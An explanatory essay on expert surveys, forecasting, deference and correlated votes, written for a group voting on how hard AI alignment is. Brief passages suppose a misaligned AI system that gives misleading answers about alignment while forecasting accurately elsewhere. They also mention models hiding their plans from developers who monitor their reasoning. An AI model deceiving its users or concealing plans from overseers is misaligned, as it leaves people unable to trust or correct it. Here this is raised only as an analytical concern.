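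In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The table shows four of the five risks the panel rated most severe, plus misalignment, which the study describes as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
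|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

No risk fell below 5% even with mitigations. The figure for misalignment is the most relevant to how difficult alignment is, and the experts thought ordinary, affordable measures could roughly halve it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described those measures briefly, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

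In these estimates, a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms on a global scale. A very expensive software failure would count, so the 17% is not a chance of extinction. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The 18 probabilities also can't be added up, because one event could be a catastrophe under several headings. They are means, not medians, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

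After three rounds of feedback, panellists still disagreed about the worst outcomes. Most placed the expected harm near the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment was one of the risks they disagreed about most. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of past cases on which to base an estimate. They conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them. Knowing about the disagreement is still useful to a foundation, because members who delegated to a single panellist would have received only one of these conflicting views and might never have heard about the others.

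### Timelines and what researchers fear

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel of AI specialists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a survey held that April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

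The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (80% multiplied by 50%). News reports tend to leave out the condition and shorten the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

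AGI has no accepted test, so the institute asks whether the panel will agree. That makes the question answerable, but similar wording has caused confusion before. In another question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that events had matched a rapid-progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which early descriptions presented as the probability of rapid progress. Someone 60% sure that most of the panel would choose that scenario could have given quite a different figure for the expected share. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

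Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but usually ask each of them less. In the newest one, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents said they want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference, which a researcher could hold whether they put the chance of disaster at 2% or 50%.

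For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 without asking for probabilities. Among other questions, they asked what one thing about AI worried respondents most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate. That is fair as a description of researchers' priorities, but the figure is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 5% can still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

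The gap between the researchers in the 2023 survey and the Harvard audience, who answered a slightly different question, shows how much a headline figure depends on such choices. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and the audience's was around 50%, or ten times as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports means of 16.2% for the researchers and 50.5% for the audience, which is only about three times as high. A foundation that took its figure from one of these groups could cite a real survey for a number as low as 5% or as high as 50%.

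### Invitations and low response rates

Whoever chooses the experts therefore strongly influences the result. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and they acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. They also cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes considerably higher probabilities than superforecasters did. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted AI papers online, including social scientists and engineers who only use AI tools. Both lists are defensible, so people could choose the one more likely to support their existing view of AI risk.

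Many invited experts never reply. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors. About 7.6% began the questionnaire, and the final analysis included 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. This can happen when people decline because of their opinions, and at least one such case is documented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought their framing promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited. If many others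 declined for the same reason, the survey underrepresented sceptics.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that its staff looked up demographic details of people who had not responded and compared them with those who had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This rules out some distortions, such as a sample consisting mainly of students, but not the one Dietterich's refusal suggests, because the staff could not look up non-respondents' views on extinction. AI Impacts has a better reply on framing. It asks about several topics in more than one way and publishes how much the answers change, so readers can see how much a result depends on its wording.

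Repeating a survey also helps, because it shows how expert opinion changes. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, and the Forecasting Research Institute goes further by surveying the same people again. In 2025 and 2026 it asked its panel how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 means the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel may be biased in one direction, but a constant bias can't explain the rise. So a group that distrusts the level of expert concern can still learn from whether it is rising or falling.

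Delegation also depends on who is invited. Someone chose the foundation's 101 members, most of them will delegate to people they have met, and no one will publish a response rate.

O'Donovan and colleagues raise a different objection to surveys like the 2023 one. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a good argument against quoting a single median, but a weaker one against asking for probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues needed experts' probabilities to measure how much of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. They found that each accounted for about half.

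### Track records and AI forecasters

Equal weights ignore real differences in skill, and on short-range questions those differences are large. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and AI programs known as bots. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When the organisers added the weaker bots and pooled all 274, the result was much worse, 12 points behind the professionals. If the same questions were used both to pick the top ten and to score them, luck explains some of the top ten's advantage over the full pool, but probably not most of it.

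AI systems have thus become plausible sources of judgment for a group like the foundation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on the institute's own test. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this makes good forecasts much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas anybody can put a question to a model today.

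Some of this skill may come from copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions are taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the test scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. Few people bet much money on whether alignment will hold in 2040, so a system that depends on market prices would have little to copy on that question.

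Scoring also suits only some questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the Metaculus contest for spring 2026, in which all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Forecasters can use base rates and news coverage to predict such events, and they get a definite answer within weeks. A catastrophe from misaligned AI has no base rate, and the forecaster's score would arrive too late to use.

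Short-range scores have not separated the rival camps, even on questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, who had a slight, statistically insignificant edge. If the foundation had weighted the two groups by their scores, its long-range forecast would hardly have changed. The camps can agree about next year's test results and still disagree about what happens once AI systems do most AI research, and only the second question matters much for alignment.

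Forecasters of every kind have also kept underestimating AI. As an example of a forecast that was too low, Alexander cites one from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel had given a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but Alexander describes a pattern repeated every year. When a whole field underestimates AI, weighting its members by accuracy can't correct the error, because even the most accurate forecasts are too low.

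A good record can also fail to transfer from one kind of question to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best reputations for predicting AI earned them on technical questions, by extending trends in computing power and capability. Their political and cultural predictions mostly did worse, Nardo says, and politics now has more influence on how AI turns out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the gravest consequences. It is still unclear whether past accuracy identifies good judges of AI risk.

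The foundation would also need a harder type of forecast, about cause and effect: how the chance of a catastrophe changes if it funds more alignment research. Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025 found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. The institute is testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. They can't check forecasts about a real alignment grant this way.

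A member could go further and treat an AI model as a delegate, casting whatever vote the model recommends. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that people should replace their own reasons with the output of a demonstrably more reliable system. The argument for this view is that if the system is more accurate than you, mixing in your own opinion only lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects it because AI systems give few signs of when they are wrong, and their general success may persuade users that the systems have already considered everything relevant. He proposes that people instead count the output as one strong reason among others, and withhold or revisit their deference when the question lies outside the area where the system has been shown to be reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when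 the user knows something that the system probably did not consider.

Long-range alignment fully meets the first condition, and the record of underestimating AI progress arguably meets the second. Another reason for caution applies to few other subjects. An AI system whose aims conflicted with its users' could predict car deliveries accurately for years and still give misleading answers about how hard such systems are to align.

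## The case for judging independently

Delegation and expert surveys both let most members leave the hard thinking to somebody else. Many people who write about AI risk consider this a mistake and want members to form and state their own judgments. They have argued about it for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites used by rationalists and effective altruists. Hardly any of them want to abolish deference. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its sharper critics, accepts in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that other people know more than you about many things, but he objects to what an opinion loses when someone else adopts it.

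### What a borrowed opinion lacks

A borrowed opinion comes without the reasoning behind it. Suppose Ruth thinks present alignment methods have a 70% chance of being enough, mainly because she expects developers to be able to read a model's reasoning while it works. If an experiment shows that models can hide their plans from developers who do this, Ruth will lower her estimate. Ines, who copied only the 70%, can't tell whether the experiment matters. She also can't tell what to fund, because she can't tell from the number which methods are likely to fail.

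Delegating a vote avoids part of this problem. Ruth casts Ines's vote along with her own, so if Ruth changes her mind before the vote, both votes change. But Ines also makes her own decisions, such as which grant applications to recommend, and for those she has only the number.

Benson-Tilsen adds that acting on a borrowed view is discouraging, because you can't fully see why the action is good. He also argues that it makes learning seem pointless, since someone who will follow a trusted expert whatever they read has little reason to read. A group of such people takes in less new information, and its members all leave the same possibilities unexplored. He gives no data for these claims. The one about learning is plausible, but the effect on motivation must vary a lot between people, since many nurses work hard on treatment plans they could not have written.

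People who defer to an expert can also get the expert's opinion wrong. They may infer it from the expert's behavior, take a public relations statement as sincere, or rely on inaccurate news coverage. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports substantial errors in several news articles about the group's forecasts, including one in the Guardian. A reader who tried to defer to the group by relying on such articles could have adopted a view that none of its forecasters held.

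### Leaning on one thinker

Benson-Tilsen's main example of harmful deference is his own field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to develop and popularise the concern about misaligned AI. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen recalls working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, in 2016. When people asked him why, he explained how it might help to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting, and because he himself knew maths.

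He thinks that deference of this kind led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He also considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, so in his view deference did harm even though people had chosen the right person to defer to. His claim that deference was the cause is hard to verify, because people with mathematical training might have chosen technical work anyway.

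His remedy is for people to say when they are deferring. If Ines says that she expects trouble mainly because Ruth does, her listeners can examine Ruth's reasons and check that Ruth really thinks so. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, makes the same request about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. He suspects that everything people in his community know about the subject may come from about ten people. One of his readers, Evan Gaensbauer, remembers more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen opinions carried about as much information as one.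 A public record of delegations would show such dependence even if nobody mentioned it.

Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy for years, replied to Benson-Tilsen that disclosure would not have fixed the real mistake. He listed errors that he said were obvious at the time, including the belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. He argued that people planning a career in the field could have studied such questions themselves, and should have distinguished Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the background from his judgment about what to do. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a career to master and that newcomers have to defer on most of them. Both points seem right, because newcomers who must defer to someone about how the problem works can still do so without adopting that person's plan.

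### Keeping two numbers

*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) proposes a compromise that uses the same distinction as Lewis. People keep two beliefs separate: their independent impression, which other people's arguments may inform, and their all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account that others disagree. Ines might say that her own reading suggests a 35% chance that present methods will suffice, but that Ruth's disagreement moves her to 55%. Aird bases his decisions on his all-things-considered belief, but he tries to be clear about which belief he is reporting, partly to prevent people from copying one another's conclusions.

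A commenter called Emrik, writing under Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), gives an example of why the distinction matters. Two people start with the same odds on a claim, 1:6, or about 14%. After seeing separate pieces of evidence, one ends up at 2:1 (67%) and the other at 1:2 (33%). Averaging their probabilities gives 50%, which is wrong. The second person's evidence tripled her odds, from 1:6 to 1:2. The first person should therefore triple his own odds to 6:1, or about 86%, even though her estimate was lower than his.

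The calculation works only if her 33% is an independent impression. If she had already moved towards his view, he would be counting his own evidence twice. The calculation also requires a shared starting point and evidence that does not overlap, so it doesn't apply to Lewis's two judges of the oak, who had looked at the same tree and discussed it.

People may find the two numbers hard to keep apart, and several of Aird's readers expected them to blend over time. The forum's entry on *Independent impression* records a related difficulty that the economist Robin Hanson raised in 2009. Someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopaedia and someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago both rely on others, to different degrees, and it is unclear where an independent impression ends.

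One reader, xccf, disputed Aird's rule that people should base decisions on their all-things-considered beliefs. If everyone chose a career that way, xccf argued, they might all prepare for the same most likely scenario, whereas careers based on independent impressions would spread across many. xccf added that people understand their own reasons better and find them more motivating. Aird agreed about understanding and motivation, but replied that skills differ. If Alice is much better suited to the work Bob thinks important, and Bob to the work Alice thinks important, both may do more good by swapping.

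Lewis's warning about counting the same opinion several times applies to votes, which neither of them was discussing. If Ines votes according to her 55%, her vote partly reflects Ruth's opinion, but the record shows it as entirely her own.

### Decision-makers, explorers and forecasters

Savoie thinks people should defer less as they learn more. He compares a driver who has never opened the bonnet with a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars. The driver should trust the mechanic, while the hobbyist may find that the mechanic knows less than he does about a rare engine. Similarly, a newcomer with little time does well to follow a charity evaluator's recommendations. But if someone has read for hundreds of hours and knows of good projects that others have missed, she wastes that knowledge by handing her donations to professional grantmakers. Savoie also warns against deferring on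 value judgments, such as how much extra income is equal in value to saving a life, because research gives experts much less of an advantage there.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert replied that most people, including many effective altruists, still give their own beliefs too much weight. In his experience, critics often attack a long-standing practice without considering that the people behind it may have thought about it for much longer. Savoie answered that time spent thinking is a poor guide when an organisation hires people who already share its outlook. He also listed projects that seemed very valuable to him although experienced people had advised against them. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but that example now supports Schubert, because FTX collapsed five months later and a jury convicted its founder of fraud.

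Emrik suggests that how much to defer depends on a person's role as well as their knowledge:

- **Decision-makers** allocate money or other resources. They need accurate beliefs and should defer whenever somebody else probably has better information.
- **Explorers** look for ideas that the community has missed. They should avoid sharing everybody else's beliefs, since an unsolved problem may need an approach that most people reject.
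- **Forecasters** supply beliefs for others to rely on. They need to be accurate, and also careful not to pass on a popular opinion as if it were their own finding.

Explorers should disagree because a field can be more likely to find a solution when its members try different approaches. Suppose ten alignment researchers can each pursue their own approach, with a 10% chance of success, or join a respected leader whose approach has a 20% chance. Joining the leader doubles each researcher's chance of working on a successful approach. But if all ten join, the field has a 20% chance of finding a solution, compared with 65% if they pursue ten separate approaches that succeed or fail independently. Explorers can still use other people's judgment to decide what to investigate. One reader of *Dangers of deference* treats a trusted colleague's surprising view as a reason to look into the subject,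 without adopting the view.

Given these roles, Ines should look for a forecaster to delegate to. The most original thinker she knows may be an explorer who is deliberately working on ideas that are probably wrong. A decision-maker can also be a poor choice, because their well-informed opinions may belong to other people. Few people fit a single role all the time, so Ines may have to ask Ruth whether she is stating her considered view or defending a research bet.

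Anyone pooling judgments should also ask why people hold the views they state. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes epistemic deferring, where you adopt a view because someone probably knows better, from deferring to authority, where you go along with a view because of your position. Deferring to authority helps groups coordinate. If a foundation's director decides to plan for very capable AI within five years, the staff can carry out the plan without believing the forecast. But over time they may come to believe it. If they then vote on AI risk, the group will count the director's planning assumption as many separate judgments.

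Cotton-Barratt adds that deference can fail even when the expert knows best, because too little information passes between the expert and the person deferring. In the extreme case, someone reads one article by an expert and guesses what the expert would advise. A vote on a clearly worded question is less prone to this problem than a decision about a particular grant, where the expert needs to know the details.

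### One person's track record

How much should a record of past predictions count when choosing whom to trust? Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, wrote after an essay in which Yudkowsky expressed near-certainty that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel's own estimate for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits. He thought that many readers were giving Yudkowsky's confidence too much weight, and he collected earlier predictions that had gone badly:

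- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought that it would probably destroy humanity.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement creating an AI that would rapidly improve itself without much computing power. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, both of which have since proved central.

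Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples of failures, which is a serious weakness because such a list can't show how often someone is right or whether rival forecasters did better. He later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion, though he still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of it, since overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early.

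The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that Garfinkel's method favors people who never make bold claims, because they have no conspicuous failures, and that it makes someone who publishes independent impressions look worse than someone who reports a blend of everybody's views. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and he ranked Yudkowsky above almost everyone on that measure.

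Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this may suit researchers but not people who must make decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that were right, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity would matter in only one future in 10,000, because AI would end humanity in the rest. At 50%, it would matter in half of them. A funder's estimate of the value of preventing such a pandemic therefore changes about 5,000-fold depending on whom they believe.

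In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Ngo proposes asking what each person's whole outlook recommends and dividing resources among the recommendations, rather than adopting other people's probabilities. One reader of the LessWrong version preferred to combine the outlooks themselves, since most make strong claims about only a few things and seldom clash directly. Shah pointed out that dividing resources still requires giving each person a weight. Cutting one person's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, so people would still disagree about whom to trust.

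Shah and Garfinkel have the stronger argument when the vote is on how hard alignment is. Delegating that vote means letting someone else estimate a probability, and people who are good at finding important ideas don't necessarily estimate probabilities well. Ngo is right that researchers should read original thinkers, even those who forecast poorly.

### Votes from people who know little

Exploring separately helps in research because one success among ten projects can be enough, since everybody can use it. Voting doesn't have this advantage, because a mistaken vote cancels a correct one. Suppose that 11 of the foundation's 101 members have studied alignment and are each right 80% of the time, that the other 90 have not studied it, and that all of them judge independently. If only the 11 vote, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. The table shows what happens if everybody votes.

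| Competence of the other 90 | Majority of all 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.55 | 94% |
| 0.60 | 99.4% |

The extra votes help only if the 90 have a competence above about 0.59. Adding votes from members who guess at random makes the group less accurate, because those votes often outweigh the informed members' lead. At a competence of 0.45, the 90 outvote the informed members so often that the group is usually wrong.

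Asking these members to evaluate the arguments themselves may not make them independent either. Emrik, replying to Clarke, observes that someone who hears technical reasons for an AI timeline may think they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. People also tend to repeat arguments that support their own side, so the arguments that reach members have already been filtered. Selection shapes expert opinion too, both in alignment research and in other fields. Emrik notes that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the survey. People who can't check a technical argument are exposed to these filters whether or not they delegate.

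People who delegate can keep thinking for themselves. Benson-Tilsen describes deferring "inquisitively", which means treating another person's opinion as a challenge to investigate. Ines could leave her vote with Tomas while she studies the subject, publish what she finds, and take the vote back when she has reason to think her own judgment would improve the result.

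## Correlated opinions and the failure of the jury theorem

Condorcet's independence assumption can fail even when nobody copies anybody. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, show this with an imagined case. Towards the end of 2007, a government asks a large panel of economists whether a recession is coming, forbids them to talk to one another, and adopts the majority view. The economists all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same faulty theories. Even the weather could impair their judgment, if it gives them all a headache on the same day. Each of these is a common cause, meaning something that affects many judgments at once, so the economists tend to be right or wrong together.

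The foundation's 101 members are probably in a similar position, since all the experiments they can read about involve AI systems much weaker than the ones they are voting about.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

The correlation between two people's errors, written r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose n people make equally accurate estimates, and every pair has the same correlation r. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

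n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones. Variance is the average squared size of the random error. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. When estimates are correlated, their errors cancel less, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate, where r is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. The effective number is the inverse of that fraction, n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

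At a correlation of 0.2, 100 people count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent people. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.2 no crowd counts as more than 5.

| Correlation r | 11 people count as | 101 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 101 | none |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
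| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.2 would be hard to notice. If two people are each right 60% of the time, learning that one is right raises the other's chance of being right only to 68%. The effect on a large group is much bigger. If individual forecasts typically miss by 20 percentage points, the average of 100 independent forecasts will typically miss by 2. At a correlation of 0.2, the average will miss by about 9, and asking a million more people would barely reduce that error.

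The formula applies to the correlation between experts' errors, not their opinions. Pivato (2017) points out in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that two perfectly reliable experts always agree, but their errors aren't correlated because they make none. The effective number also describes the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority is right, which depends on why the opinions are correlated.

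### When everybody relies on the same framework

Suppose all 101 members approach alignment with the same framework, such as the assumption that methods that work on today's systems will, with modest changes, work on much stronger ones. The framework has a 70% chance of being sound. Each member is right 80% of the time if it is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. Apart from this shared framework, they judge independently.

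On average, a member is right 65% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). If 101 such people judged independently, their majority would be right 99.9% of the time, but this group's majority is right only 70% of the time. When the framework is sound, about 81 members vote correctly, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When it isn't, only about 30 do, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Adding members therefore can't raise the majority's accuracy meaningfully above 70%, the probability that the framework is sound.

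| Number of voters | Majority right, shared framework | Majority right, independent voters at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| 11 | 71.5% | 85.1% |
| 101 | 70.0% | 99.9% |

Eleven voters do slightly better than 101 because a small group sometimes reaches the right answer by chance when the framework is misleading. The correlation between any two members here is about 0.23, so the effective number of independent voters among the 101 is 4.2. Even that figure overstates the accuracy of their majority vote, since three independent voters would be right more often.

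Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that shared evidence limits how reliable a jury can become, however large it is. They imagine the wind blowing an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. Adding jurors only means that more people see the same hair. In the model, an ideal interpreter reads the evidence as well as anyone could, and each juror is more likely than not to agree with this interpreter. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the interpreter's verdict, so its chance of being correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is below certainty. Dietrich and List note that in most earlier models with moderately dependent votes, large juries still approached certainty, only more slowly.

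They think this describes all courtroom cases and many expert panels. It probably describes alignment too. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and that all the available evidence, ideally interpreted, has a 75% chance of pointing to the right answer. Then even a unanimous vote by 10,000 researchers couldn't justify more than 75% confidence. Raising that limit would take new evidence, such as another experiment, rather than a larger poll. A foundation that finds the experts' answer too uncertain should therefore consider funding better evidence before funding a larger poll.

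A shared difficulty can even make large groups less accurate than small ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which a question is equally likely to be easy or difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones, or 74% on average. A small group is right about 75% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on easy questions and almost always wrong on difficult ones, so its accuracy falls towards 50%, and a thousand voters would do worse than one.

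Their replacement for Condorcet's theorem rules out such cases with a different competence assumption. For any distance from one half, voters must be at least as likely to face a question on which their competence is that far above one half as one on which it is that far below. If they also judge independently once all the common causes are fixed, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. Their accuracy approaches the proportion of easy questions, those on which each voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the proportion on which voters are equally likely to be right or wrong. If 80% of questions are easy and voters are more likely wrong than right on the other 20%, it approaches 80%. The 101 members break the new competence assumption, since their competence might well be 0.3 but is never 0.7, which is why their accuracy falls slightly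 between 11 and 101 voters.

Education matters more in this version of the theorem. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough crowd of barely competent voters is almost certain to be right, so educating them would add little. When common causes influence voters' opinions, better training or discussion can turn some difficult questions into easy ones, which raises the limit on how accurate any large group can be.

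### When correlation does little harm

In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds, with no ceiling on accuracy, if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to questions with more than two answers and to numerical estimates. His main condition is that the average covariance, an unscaled measure of correlation, shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

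Correlation between friends can meet this condition. If each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of ten friends and none with anyone else's, a group of 101 counts as 16.8 independent people and a group of 10,001 as about 1,667. Friends duplicate much of one another's information, but a larger group contains more circles of friends. Pivato proves that very large groups still find the right answer when only direct contacts are correlated, so long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the group. This holds even if a few people have enormous numbers of contacts. It also holds after discussion, if people move towards a weighted average of their own and others' opinions and no single person has too much influence.

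A group whose members all share a framework or body of evidence does not meet the condition, because each new member's opinions correlate with the others' as strongly as the existing members' do. It therefore matters whether AI experts mostly resemble a few close colleagues or the whole field depends on the same assumptions. Ten thousand researchers in many separate circles could be very informative, but much less so if they all extrapolated from the same dozen systems.

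Pivato also notes that negative correlation helps, because one person's mistakes then tend to offset another's. He suggests that a free press and varied ways of thinking can encourage it. Opposing factions can too, although the positive correlation within each faction may outweigh the benefit.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that respected opinion leaders need not damage a group's judgment. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time and doesn't vote. Two voters are each right 55% of the time and at first agree with the leader as often as chance would predict, about 53% of the time. They then begin to defer a little and agree with the leader 60% of the time, which raises their accuracy to 60%. They are both right at once 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so their chances of being right are still independent. If the same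 held for all 101 members of the foundation's group, the majority's accuracy would rise from about 84% to 98%.

The example proves that deference and independence are compatible, but it relies on an odd pattern. Estlund's two voters always agree with each other when the leader is wrong, and disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right. These two effects cancel exactly, and nothing about ordinary deference would make them do so.

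A more natural assumption is that each voter decides separately after hearing the leader. To keep the other numbers the same, suppose each is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% when the leader is wrong. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between them is only about 0.01. But a majority of 101 is right about 90% of the time, compared with 98% if the voters were independent and equally accurate, because the vote is no better than a coin toss when the leader is wrong. That is still better than the 84% they would achieve without deferring. In a group of 1,001, however, voters who ignored the leader would reach 99.9%, while those who deferred would stay at 90%. Mild deference to a good leader can therefore make a group of the foundation's size more accurate but a much larger group less accurate.

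The case is clearer when people follow a leader completely. Estlund agrees that if two voters always follow a leader who is right 70% of the time, their votes are not independent. Delegated votes are dependent in the same way, since each is right exactly when the final voter's is.

### When the best delegate depends on the news

Members usually choose their delegates before they know everything that will bear on the vote. Suppose Ines delegates in March, a laboratory publishes a report on the safety of its newest system in April, and the group votes in May. The report may be accurate or misleading, and it may help some voters while confusing others. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues study this situation in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026). In their model, people delegate first, then everyone sees a public signal with two possible values, and then the final voters vote. Each voter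 has a separate competence for each value of the signal. Given the signal, votes are independent.

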